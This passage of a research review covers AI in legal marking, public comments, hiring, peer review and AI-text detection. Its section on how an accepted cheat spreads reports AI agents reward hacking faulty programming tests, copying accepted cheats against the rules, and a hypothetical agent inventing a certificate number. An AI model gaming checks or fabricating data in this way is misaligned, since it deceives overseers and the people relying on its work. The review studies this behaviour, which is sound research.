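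| Model that wrote the ruling | Examiners' mark (out of 100) | GPT-4o's mark (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 |

The pass mark was 50, so GPT-4o would have passed three rulings that the examiners failed. They disagreed most over the use of legal provisions, for which the examiners gave every ruling 0 out of 30 and GPT-4o gave every ruling 28. One ruling cited articles of law that do not exist, which someone could have discovered by looking them up. GPT-4o also gave nearly the same mark to all three, although the examiners considered Bielik's ruling far worse than the others.

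Self-preference does not explain this, because GPT-4o gave its highest mark to a model from a different company. The examiners thought the rulings were mostly well phrased, and GPT-4o may have mistaken fluent legal language for sound reasoning. The experiment covered only three rulings from one exam, and the models that wrote and marked them are now old.

*BriefMe* (2025) reports a more favourable result for an AI judge of short pieces of legal argument. In small studies, the judge's scores for summaries of arguments received an average rating of 4.6, compared with 2.4 to 4.2 for human assessors' scores. The judge worked from guides to writing effective briefs. It is much easier to tell from the text alone whether an argument is clearly written than whether it applies the right law.

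### What models leave out of public comments

A poor judge can misread submissions, and in rulemaking some arguments may never be submitted because people ask a chatbot what to say. Spangher and colleagues tested this with DOCKETBench, a benchmark built from their collection of public comments. They asked five models, the newest of which was GPT-5, how 558 proposed rules should change and compared the answers with what real commenters had said.

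Only 18% to 30% of the models' claims matched a claim that any human commenter had made. Most of the others made a different point about a topic that people had raised. Some of these may have been good points that the human commenters had missed, since the benchmark measures resemblance to human comments, not quality. The models were much better at imitating how people argue and write, with matches of 65% to 82%, so an official would struggle to tell from the style that anything was missing.

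The researchers also measured how often a model and a commenter took the same side when both addressed the same point. The models generally agreed most with government bodies, at rates of up to 68%, and usually least with labour unions. Llama-3.3-70B agreed with unions 26% of the time and GPT-5 61% of the time. Human commenters agreed with one another about 75% of the time, although they too were less likely to agree with unions than with other groups.

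Telling a model to write as a union or an advocacy group changed the share of its claims that matched human ones by about two percentage points at most. It changed the GPT models' agreement with unions by only a few points, but the Llama models' by 10 to 18. Giving GPT-5 facts and studies from comments on other rules helped more, raising its share of matching claims from 18% to 25%, so the models seem to have lacked information more than instructions.

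The kinds of claims also differed, as a comparison with GPT-5-mini shows.

| Share of claims that | Human commenters | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| suggest modifying the proposal | 44% | 86% |
| oppose the proposal | 30% | 5% |
| argue about procedure | 16% | 60% |
| appeal to values | 27% | 5% |
| draw on experience | 6% | 1% |

An agency that received only comments like these would get plenty of suggested edits but might not realise that many people wanted it to drop the rule. It would also find it harder to see which parts of the rule worried people most, because the models commented on nearly every provision, while human commenters concentrated on some and didn't mention more than half.

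Safety would also receive less attention, since it was the subject of about three-quarters of the unions' claims but only 6% of the models'. A chatbot won't have the information that a particular machine's guard jams in cold weather unless someone who works with the machine provides it.

These results don't necessarily apply to every comment written with AI, mainly because the models in the benchmark had no user to give them information. A worker could describe the faulty guard to a chatbot.

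### How an accepted cheat spreads

Submissions can also influence later ones. A bidder's software might use winning bids as examples, and an official's software might use past approvals. If one of those examples succeeded by cheating, other AI systems may copy it.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, most of which ran on a single OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming task with a faulty test that a correct program would fail. The rules prohibited code designed to get around the tests and required agents to report the problem if they could not complete the task.

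When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% when they could see a teammate's cheat that the system had marked as accepted. An automated check had applied that label only because the code passed the faulty test, but many agents cited the label as a reason to copy the cheat.

Correcting the record afterwards only partly reduced copying. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, and 68% still copied it when a note said an audit had reversed the decision. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code still showed how to pass the test, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheats also cheated.

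Warnings worked much better if the system had not already accepted an earlier cheat. After a teammate pointed out the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated when the earlier cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the system had accepted it.

The behaviour also depended on the model and on what the agent could see. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where an accepted cheat was in view. Vaid notes, however, that another study found an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. The difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

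The experiments covered only programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Agents had no honest way to pass the test, whereas in most institutions an honest bidder can win a contract and an honest applicant can get a job. Applicants also rarely see one another's applications.

Something similar could happen when a form asks for information that does not exist. Suppose a tender website requires a certificate number, but one trade has no such certificate. An honest firm leaves the box empty and the website rejects its bid. Another firm's AI agent makes up a number and the website accepts its bid. If later agents use that bid as a template, they may make up numbers too. An official who finds the first false number a month later can cancel that bid, but she also has to find any bids that copied it and fix the form. Checking the number before the website accepted the first bid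 would have prevented more of the damage.

### From the laboratory to real decisions

Xu and colleagues could attribute a preference to the source of the text because both summaries in their experiment described the same person. A real screener compares different people, whose experience usually varies far more than their writing. A strong preference between two descriptions of the same nurse might therefore seldom affect a choice between a nurse with ten years' experience and one with two.

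The effect on real applicants also depends on how many of them use AI, how often they happen to use the employer's model, and what instructions the employer's software gives that model, all of which the experiments had to assume. Pagan and colleagues used real CVs and job advertisements, but none of the candidates had applied for the advertised jobs. People usually apply for work they think they can do, so real applicants might be harder to rank, and small differences in wording would then have more influence.

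Some of the measurements also rely on AI judges. DOCKETBench used GPT-4o-mini to decide which claims matched, and Vaid's experiments used language models to confirm which agents had cheated. The researchers checked such labels. For example, Spangher and colleagues compared the judge's decisions with human ones on 52 pairs of claims and found 87% agreement. But if the judge tended to miss one group's arguments, an overall agreement rate from so few pairs might not reveal it.

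The AI judges and screeners also worked without outside checks or a careful human reader. In a real institution, either might catch many of the same errors. None of the hiring experiments led to an actual hire, so they can show that a screener passed over a candidate whose CV looked stronger, but not whether that person would have been better at the job.

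## Experiments on people who check AI output

Researchers can test whether human reviewers correct an AI's mistakes by giving them output with known errors and counting how many they catch. In recent experiments, some people followed a biased tool almost exactly, while specialists who had already formed a view seldom changed it in response to a tool.

### How to measure automation bias

Automation bias is a person's tendency to accept a machine's output when their own examination would have shown it wrong. High overall accuracy can hide it. Suppose an official checks 100 AI-written summaries, 10 of which contain a serious error. If she approves all 100, 90 of her decisions are right, but she has missed every error. Researchers therefore have to measure how many errors people catch separately from their overall accuracy.

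An experiment also has to establish what officials would have done without the AI. If officials who work alone get 7 of 10 difficult cases right, and similar officials who see the AI's summary first get only 4 right, automation bias explains 3 of the 6 cases the second group got wrong. The other 3 were too hard for these officials anyway, so telling them to trust the AI less would not help with those.

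Researchers often plant errors in the AI's output so that they know the right answers. They may show the output to some participants and not others, or ask participants to commit to a view before seeing it. They should also count how often people reject correct output, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error without distinguishing correct output from incorrect output.

Omissions are especially hard to catch. A reader can look up a fabricated citation, but nothing in a draft brief points to an important case that the AI left out. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) observes that in legal drafting, the only way to find the missing case is to redo the research. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven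 they missed were all deletions. Most experiments on people, however, test whether they catch wrong answers rather than omissions.

Doubts about whether people can effectively check a model's output predate chatbots. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which giving people a model's score did not make their decisions more accurate and sometimes widened the racial disparity in them. It also cites a 2018 study of judges in Kentucky, who changed their decisions in response to a risk tool but later drifted back to their earlier practice. In 2022, Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, reviewed 41 policies that called for human oversight. He argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies require, and that the promise of oversight can make a flawed tool seem acceptable. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that a form of oversight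 works before relying on it.

### Recruiters who follow a biased tool

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked people recruited online to each screen résumés for four jobs. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unsuitable. Anyone who rejected the fifth candidate had to choose two people from one racial group and one from the other.

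Participants did the first job without AI. For the other three, they saw simulated AI recommendations, which were balanced, moderately biased or entirely in favour of one group. The analysis covered 1,526 decisions by 528 people.

For high-status jobs such as nurse practitioner, people without AI chose a mostly White shortlist 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only White candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-White candidates. When the AI was moderately biased, people reproduced its preferences almost exactly. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor shifted towards them. Taking a test of unconscious bias beforehand appeared to change some choices by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

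However, none of these choices was a mistake on its own. The four main candidates were equally good, so following the AI was a reasonable way to break a tie, and reading the résumés more carefully would not have shown that a recommendation was wrong. The discrimination is visible only across many shortlists, so someone who compares a year of them is more likely to find it than a manager who reviews one.

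The experiment also provides little evidence about whether people would reject an unsuitable candidate recommended by the AI, because the AI never recommended one. Participants still chose the unsuitable candidate in 15% of the original trials, and the researchers excluded those trials.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals do better than people recruited online. The researchers asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions. Some received advice from an AI designed to be fair, and others from one that discriminated.

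The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whichever AI it came from, and were no more likely to depart from discriminatory advice than from fair advice. An employer that monitored only how often its managers overruled the software might have been reassured, since they did so almost half the time. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The European Commission's summary of the study concludes that they need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

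Applicants may value a human review whether or not it corrects anything. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites two studies in which applicants thought more highly of an employer when a manager reviewed an AI's decision to reject them. An employer could therefore benefit from adding a reviewer who changes no decisions.

### Forming a view before seeing the AI's

Wilson's participants saw the résumés and the recommendations together. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts first estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. The researchers recorded whether the revision moved an expert's estimate across a 25% threshold.

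In 560 assessments, experts changed their answer to agree with the AI only 67 times. The AI led them to abandon a correct answer in 38 of those cases and to correct a mistake in 29. The researchers report an automation bias rate of about 7%, which is the 38 abandoned correct answers as a share of all 560 assessments. Because the AI was right in many of those assessments, the rate doesn't measure how often the experts caught its errors.

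*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) also asked people to commit to an answer before they received advice. Members of the US public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of cases, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups made the opposite mistake, rejecting good advice, more often. Forming a view first may protect people from a bad tool partly by making them harder to persuade in general.

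These rates are much lower than one would expect from the hiring results. The main reason may be the type of task rather than the order of the steps, because an expert can see the right answer in a tissue sample, but there is no right answer when choosing among four equally good candidates.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Bogers, 2026) provides evidence in the other direction. It compared candidate lists on a real recruitment platform and found that the fairest lists by gender came from recruiters who saw the AI's suggestions first and then searched the CV database themselves. Seeing the AI's answer early may do less harm if the person still does the work afterwards.

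An official who reads every submission before opening the AI's summary loses most of the time the summary was meant to save. Doing this for only a random sample would take less time. It would not correct errors in the other submissions, but her office would learn how often her independent view differs from the one she reaches with the AI's help.

### Time, sources and the effort of disagreeing

More time should help reviewers, but few of these experiments measured how much. Wilson and colleagues gave every participant the same four minutes, to match the fast pace of real screening. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts under time pressure did not abandon correct answers more often, but when they did abandon one, their estimates were further from the truth.

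*Counting the Bandages* (2026) examines when checking is worth the time. In its example, a reviewer can check nine lines of a draft against the source at three minutes each, so a full check takes 27 minutes. An uncaught error takes 600 minutes to fix. If a share q of drafts contains an error, a full check saves 600q minutes on average, so it is worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error.

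The reviewers in this experiment were AI models, so the results may not carry over to people. When told the error rate, they made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of reviews. They switched from none to all nine at an error rate between 2% and 5%, close to the calculated threshold. In a separate test that limited lookups, they caught none of the defective drafts with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine.

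The arithmetic applies to people too. If AI improves until only 1% of its drafts are wrong, a full check takes 27 minutes and saves an average of 6, so a sensible reviewer stops checking and the remaining errors get through. This calculation also assumes that the organisation that spends time checking is the one harmed by errors. In hiring, the manager spends the 27 minutes, but the rejected applicant suffers most of the harm from an error.

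A reviewer needs the source to check an AI's account of it. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists examined AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. One expert found that an AI reviewer had misquoted a paper and then criticised it for the misquoted claim. An editor who read only the review would have had no reason to doubt the criticism.

Lawyers can check citations in a database, but there seems to be no good experiment on how many fabricated citations they catch. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested AI checkers instead, using 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with planted errors. GPT-5 found 84% of the errors, but its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that are right, was only 55%. These figures imply that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms.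 Someone would still have to check each warning, which is harder for people who cannot afford a commercial legal database.

Evidence from public administration is also thin. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) reports a field experiment on extracting information from complex documents and analysing data. AI helped more with some tasks than others, but the study examined task performance, not how many AI errors staff caught.

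In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some participants had to supply a correction whenever they marked a figure as wrong. This extra work made them more likely to accept wrong figures. Paying a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect.

The same problem could arise if a reviewer must write a paragraph to overrule the AI but can agree with one click, because agreeing is less work. Requiring a short reason for either decision would remove this difference, but Beck and colleagues did not test this.

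Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than their age, sex or other demographic characteristics did. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, so they were not simply rejecting everything. An institution that assigns its keenest AI users to check AI output may be choosing the wrong people.

Expertise may help too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that resembled their own work. Many of the nine used online workers, who earned more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the result. But a manager with hundreds of applications to review also has reasons to hurry, and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study did not reliably resist bad advice.

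### Planting errors in real work

An institution could keep planting errors after it adopts a tool. For example, a manager might add a few faulty AI summaries to each official's weekly pile and warn everyone that some cases are tests. None of these experiments compared people who received such a warning with people who did not.

The closest evidence comes from *Counting the Bandages*, where AI reviewers checked more when they expected more errors. If 1% of real summaries are wrong and the manager plants errors until 6% are wrong, the expected error rate exceeds the 4.5% threshold in that example. But missing a planted error harms nobody, so an official has a reason to look for it only if someone records her misses and asks her about them.

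Planted errors would help an office estimate how many mistakes its staff catch, even if they did not make anyone more careful. If the office plants 50 errors and staff find 20, their estimated catch rate is 40%. The office cannot get this estimate from only the mistakes that somebody happened to notice. The estimate's quality depends on whether the planted errors include omissions and are as hard to spot as real ones. The office must also remove the planted errors before they affect anybody's case.

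### Four reviewers and one AI critique

*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, October 2026) reports a small test of "mutual supervision" between people and AI. It proposes that whoever critiques a research paper should not also decide how much the critique counts. If AI writes the critique, people score the paper. If people write the critiques, AI checks whether the text supports their scores. A senior academic called an area chair then makes the recommendation.

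The test used one paper that ICLR, a large machine learning conference, had rejected in 2025. ChatGPT 5.1 wrote a critique without giving a score. Four newly recruited researchers read the critique and scored the paper, and they could also open the paper. On ICLR's scale, 3 means reject, 5 is just below the acceptance threshold, 6 is just above it and 8 means accept.

The four recruits gave scores of 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers, who had each written their own critique, had given 3, 6, 6 and 8. The average fell only from 5.75 to 5.25, but most of the disagreement disappeared.

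This could mean that the recruits had adopted the AI's view. They all worked from the same list of strengths and weaknesses, and two of the four never opened the paper. Wang and colleagues suggest that such a detailed critique may have anchored everyone's scores near the borderline. If so, an area chair who saw four similar scores might mistake one AI's selection of issues for agreement among four independent reviewers.

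But the recruits did not converge on the AI's score. When the researchers asked ChatGPT which score its critique supported, it answered 8. All four recruits read the same critique and thought less of the paper. They seem to have taken the facts from the AI and judged for themselves how much those facts mattered.

The choice of paper may also explain some of the agreement. Wang and colleagues chose it partly because its original reviewers disagreed so widely, and a new group of four would probably have disagreed less even without AI. The study had no group working without AI for comparison. The two recruits who opened the paper both gave it a 5, so reading it made no visible difference, but two people are too few to show whether access to the source matters.

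ChatGPT found no fault with its own critique but flagged at least one problem, such as superficial or inaccurate comments, in each of the four human ones. This fits the self-preference seen in other experiments, but the AI's critique may also have been more thorough. Nobody independently established which flags were right. ChatGPT also read the original reviewers' critiques generously, inferring scores of 6, 8, 6 and 8 from them.

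All four recruits found the task easier than an ordinary review, and three thought it improved the quality of their work. The fourth, who had opened the paper, thought it reduced the quality and worried that the critique might be biased. The area chair recommended rejection, as the conference had, and found the job neither easier nor harder. The study shows that people can carry out the procedure, but it doesn't show that the procedure leads to better decisions, because it used only one paper and one model and had no known right answer.

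### AI interviews with human decisions

People may judge better when AI gathers evidence for them without recommending an answer. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested this arrangement in real hiring. A recruitment firm in the Philippines received 70,884 applications for customer service jobs and randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible applicants to an interview with an AI voice agent, an interview with a human recruiter, or a choice between the two.

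The AI told applicants that it was an AI and followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. Applicants who completed the interview then took a standardised test of language and analytical skills. A human recruiter reviewed the recording, the transcript and the test scores before deciding whether to make an offer. The main comparison covers the 40,103 applications assigned to the AI and the 13,557 assigned to a recruiter.

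| Share of all applications in the group | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

Relative to the human group, these are increases of 12%, 18% and 17%. Of the applicants who accepted an offer, 73% started work after an AI interview, compared with 69% after a human one, so the extra offers did not go to people who were less likely to turn up, as they might have if recruiters had become too lenient. About 82% of those who started in each group stayed for a month. In a 2026 version of the study, Jabarian and Henkel also report no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

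The AI may have helped by asking questions more consistently. Its interviews covered a median of nine topics, compared with five for human interviews. Most of the recruiters surveyed (61%) had predicted that AI interviews would be worse. Of the AI interviews, 7% broke down for technical reasons and 5% ended because the applicant did not want to talk to an AI.

Recruiters scored the AI interviews higher on average than their own. But when deciding on offers, they relied less on those scores and more on the language test, which did not depend on how the AI had run the conversation.

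Recruiters also took longer to make offers after AI interviews. Among people hired through remote interviews, the median time from interview to offer was 6.7 days for AI interviews and 2.6 days for human ones. The delay more than cancelled out the time saved in scheduling. Much of the difference may be time spent in a queue, so it does not show that recruiters examined the AI interviews more carefully.

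This experiment did not measure automation bias, because it included no planted errors and the AI made no recommendations for recruiters to accept or reject. Recruiters received mostly the applicant's own words, which they could check against the recording. A summary would have given them less information, and a ranking even less.

*Better Together* (2025) reports a second field experiment that supports the same conclusion. Finalists chosen with information from AI interviews passed their final interviews about 20 percentage points more often than other finalists. Both results come from hiring, where employers soon learn something about the people they pick but almost nothing about those they turn down. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian said that voice AI is probably best suited to structured jobs with many applicants. After the study, he accepted an unpaid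 advisory post at the recruitment firm.

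## Large datasets on hiring, court filings and peer review

In the experiments above, researchers decided who used AI and what it wrote. Records from websites, courts and conferences show what people did when they could choose. The best hiring records come from Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and workers around the world apply. The site logged who used its own AI writing tool. Courts and conferences seldom have such logs, so researchers usually infer AI use from the text.

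### What employers paid for a tailored proposal

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs posted on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024. Each application consists of a bid (the worker's asking price) and a short written proposal. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and in April 2023 the site gave paying members a button that drafts a proposal from the job description and the worker's profile.

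To measure how well a proposal was tailored to the job, the researchers had a language model score it 0, 1 or 2 on each of nine questions. Five questions were about the particular job, such as whether the worker had read the details and understood how complex the task was. The other four covered general qualities such as clear English and relevant experience. The job-specific scores counted double, so the maximum total was 28, which the researchers rescaled to 18. They set the job-specific scores to zero if the worker had sent almost the same text to another employer.

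For example, a proposal with full marks on the five job-specific questions and 1 on each of the others totals 20 + 4 = 24, or 15.4 after rescaling. If the worker had pasted it from an earlier application, it would score 2.6. On a small set of proposals, the model's scores were at least as close to a person's as two people's scores were to each other.

Before ChatGPT, half of the workers whose time the site could measure applied within 42 seconds of opening the job post. Workers who took longer wrote more tailored proposals, and this was true even between applications by the same person. Among those hired, workers with more tailored proposals were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers could see how tailored a proposal was but not how long the applicant had spent on it, so tailoring worked as a signal in Spence's sense.

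Employers were willing to pay more for workers with higher scores. The researchers estimated how much a higher score and a lower bid each improved a worker's chance of being hired. Before ChatGPT, a score one standard deviation higher helped as much as a bid $25.67 lower. A worker with the higher score could ask for $140 and have the same chance as an otherwise identical worker who asked for about $114. In jobs posted after March 2024, the same difference in score was worth $14.85.

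These figures understate the fall, because scores had become more spread out and a standard deviation covered more points. A single point was worth about $9 before ChatGPT and about $3 afterwards. Employers lost interest in tailoring, even though proposals differed more than before, because it no longer predicted whether a worker would finish the job well. Among proposals written with the site's tool, those that took longer were less tailored.

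The time a worker spent on the proposal still predicted a good result almost as well as before. The website's logs still recorded that time, but employers could no longer infer it from the proposal. If the website displayed the time, workers could inflate it by leaving the page open.

The average job attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards. Galdin and Silbert estimate from clicks and rankings that the number an employer considered rose only from about 12 to about 17. The site ranks applicants mostly on their reputation and past performance, not on their proposals, so a newcomer's carefully written proposal could easily go unread.

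### Estimating who loses the job

A weaker signal does not by itself show that employers hired worse people. Other things changed after 2022, including programmers' productivity with AI and the tasks employers still needed people to do. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model of the pre-ChatGPT market and used it to simulate losing the signal while everything else stayed the same.

In the model, each worker has an ability and a cost of doing the job, and the employer can see neither. The worker chooses a bid and how much effort to put into the proposal, and abler workers find that effort easier. The researchers knew how often each combination of bid and effort had led to a job, so they could infer the ability and cost that would have made each worker's choice sensible. They could then estimate how much employers valued ability.

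They also simulated the same market without informative proposals, so employers chose workers based on price and visible facts such as reputation and country. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

Visible facts about the workers were a poor substitute because they explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. Price also became more important, which hurt more able workers because their costs tended to be higher and they could not bid as low.

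Average wages fell by 5% in the simulation, and workers as a group were 4% worse off, even though they no longer spent time writing. Employers were very slightly better off, since the lower wages made up for the weaker hires. If that is right, employers have little reason to repair the process. Capable workers have the most to gain from a better test of ability, but they do not decide how employers choose.

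The 19% and 14% are probably too high as estimates of what has happened so far. The simulation removes the signal completely, but employers in 2024 still placed some value on tailoring. It also leaves out any new ways employers might test applicants, such as a small paid trial. The researchers inferred ability from bids and effort, so the result depends on whether workers choose as the model assumes.

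### Better letters, but not always more interviews

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye used the launch of the site's writing tool to study whether AI helps the person who uses it. Their data covered 5 million cover letters for jobs in web programming and internet marketing. Only workers on certain membership plans could use the tool, so the researchers compared the change in those workers' results after the launch with the change in other workers' results over the same period. They measured how closely a letter was tailored to the job post by the overlap in distinctive words between the two.

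Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.36 standard deviations. It also seems to have raised the chance of a callback (a private message from the employer) by 3.56 percentage points, from a base of about 7%. That is a large gain, but the estimate is imprecise enough that it could be due to chance, and the effect faded after two months. The results for job offers were too uncertain to show a gain or a loss.

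People who had previously written poorly tailored letters benefited most from the tool, and the best writers gained 27% less than the weakest. As the gap between writers narrowed, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 51%, and its correlation with offers fell by 79%. The correlation between review scores and callbacks rose by 5%, a small change compared with the information lost from the letters.

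Most workers submitted the AI's draft with little or no editing. For the same worker, one standard deviation more editing time was associated with a 0.31 percentage point higher chance of an offer, about half the average offer rate for AI-assisted letters. Editing may have improved the letters, but workers may also have edited most carefully when they already suited the job.

*Labor market signals* (Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, 2026, forthcoming in the *Journal of Labor Economics*) reports two field experiments on cover letters. AI improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they placed more value on good letters written by people.

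All three studies found that AI makes a letter less informative about its writer, but they differ on whether the writer benefits. One explanation is that the Freelancer.com tool improved the part employers cared about, the connection to the particular job, while AI in the other experiments mostly improved passages recruiters skimmed. The benefit on Freelancer.com may also have depended on employers not yet knowing about the tool, which would explain why it faded.

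The studies also report different findings about harm to the market as a whole, though these may be compatible. Cui, Dias and Ye saw no change in overall hiring or job completion. Galdin and Silbert's simulation predicts less hiring of the ablest workers, but it reduces total hires by only 1.5%, which would be hard to detect in real data. An employer may fill just as many posts, but with different people.

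### What an AI-text detector can establish

Outside Freelancer.com, most estimates of AI use come from detectors, which are programs that classify text as written by humans or by AI. The company Pangram sells one widely used detector. Its standard method divides a document into windows of about 250 to 350 words and flags each window that it rates at least 75% likely to contain AI-generated text. The document's score is the percentage of windows flagged, so a document can score 100% even if AI did not write every word.

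Window size can change the result considerably. *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* (NeurIPS, 2026) describes how NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, checked papers that argue for a point of view. With the standard windows, 42.7% of the papers scored 90% or more, but 12.7% did with windows of about 100 words. The shorter windows were less likely to overstate AI use but missed more of it. With them, three of ten papers written entirely by ChatGPT scored below 90%.

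Even a detector that rarely flags human writing can produce mostly false accusations if few people use AI. Suppose an institution checks 10,000 documents with a detector that catches 90% of the AI-written ones. The false positive rate is the share of human-written documents that it flags.

| Share written by AI | False positive rate | AI-written documents flagged | Human-written documents flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
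|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 in 10,000 | 1,800 | 1 | under 0.1% |
| 20% | 1 in 100 | 1,800 | 80 | 4% |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 1 | 1% |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 90 | 99 | 52% |

If p is the share of documents written by AI, s is the share of those the detector catches and f is the false positive rate, the proportion of flags that are wrong is (1 − p)f / [ps + (1 − p)f]. An institution doesn't know p, or the value of f for its own documents. A detector can therefore give a good estimate of how common AI writing is and still be a poor basis for accusing someone. In the table's second row, the detector flags 18.8% of documents, close to the true share of 20%, but 80 people face a false accusation.

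*Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) gives Pangram's own figure for its false positive rate, 1 in 10,000. When Emi ran a newer Pangram model on conference reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, it classified none of the human reviews as fully AI-generated. NeurIPS ran a similar test on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, and none scored 50% or more. That is reassuring, but a detector with a false positive rate of almost 2% could also have produced the same result by chance.

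Tests on old documents also can't show how a detector classifies the work of people whose writing has since changed, perhaps because they read so much AI text. A detector may also have trouble with text from models it wasn't trained on. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own detector, which was trained on reviews by a single DeepSeek model.

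Mixed writing is the hardest to classify. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared a new detector with Pangram's on reviews of about 600 papers submitted to the ICLR conference.

| Classification of the reviews | Pangram's detector | Sem-Detect |
|---|---|---|
| Fully AI-generated | 24% | 5% |
| Written by a person and refined by AI | 32% | 61% |
| Human | 44% | 34% |

Both detectors found AI in more than half of the reviews, but their counts of reviews written outright by AI differed almost fivefold. Nobody knows how AI was actually used in these reviews. The disagreement matters because many rules allow reviewers to polish a review with AI but forbid them to have AI write it. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) is about the difficulty of telling these two uses apart.

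### AI writing in court documents

Shah and Levy ran a detector on a sample of 1,600 court documents. It flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from 2026. False positives are unlikely to explain the increase. Because the detector flagged only 1% of the 2023 documents, its false positive rate that year cannot have been much above 1%. If it was no less accurate in 2026, false positives would account for only about one of the 18 percentage points. Sampling error is also too small to explain the increase. Even if only 200 of the documents were from 2026, the margin of error would be about five points either way.

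The increase does not show how much more judges have to read. If lawyers and self-represented litigants used AI only for documents they would have filed anyway, the share written by AI would rise without any increase in the number of filings. On Freelancer.com, by contrast, applications per job more than doubled. To find out whether the same is happening in court, researchers would need to count filings as well as classify them. They would also need to separate self-represented litigants from people with lawyers, because someone who could not previously afford to bring a case adds to the court's work in a way that a law firm that drafts faster does not.

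A flag also does not show that a document is bad. Help from a chatbot may make a self-represented litigant's filing easier for a judge to follow, but the filing may also contain fabricated citations.

### AI on both sides of peer review

Peer review provides the best measurements of AI use on both sides of an exchange. ICLR publishes its papers and reviews, so outsiders can examine them.

Emi's analysis covered about 19,000 papers submitted to ICLR's 2026 conference and more than 70,000 reviews. Pangram's detector classified 21% of the reviews as fully AI-generated and detected some AI involvement in over half. It classified 9% of the papers as more than half AI-written and 61% as mostly human-written. ICLR allowed authors to draft with AI if they disclosed it, and allowed reviewers to use AI for spelling and grammar.

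Emi reports AI-written papers and AI-written reviews separately, but these figures allow a rough estimate of how often they coincided. If AI-written reviews were spread evenly across the papers, about 1,400 of them went to papers that were mostly AI-written. With about four reviews per paper, most of those papers would have received at least one AI-written review, but only about three would have had all their reviews written by AI. So AI-written reviews of mostly AI-written papers were probably common at ICLR, but in nearly every case at least one other reviewer had apparently contributed something of their own.

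Even those three papers might not have been full AI-to-AI loops. A researcher may run an experiment herself and have AI describe it, and an area chair may read the paper before deciding. If Sem-Detect's much lower estimate for reviews is right, a paper with four AI-written reviews would have been very unlikely.

Scores were lower for papers with more AI text and higher in reviews with more AI text. The first result does not necessarily contradict the experiments in which models preferred their own writing, because people wrote or helped write most of these reviews. A fair comparison would use only AI-written reviews and test whether AI-written papers scored higher than equally good human ones. The second result suggests that some reviewers let AI choose the score. If they had used it only to express views they already held, their scores should have resembled everyone else's, unless reviewers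 who liked a paper were also more inclined to use AI.

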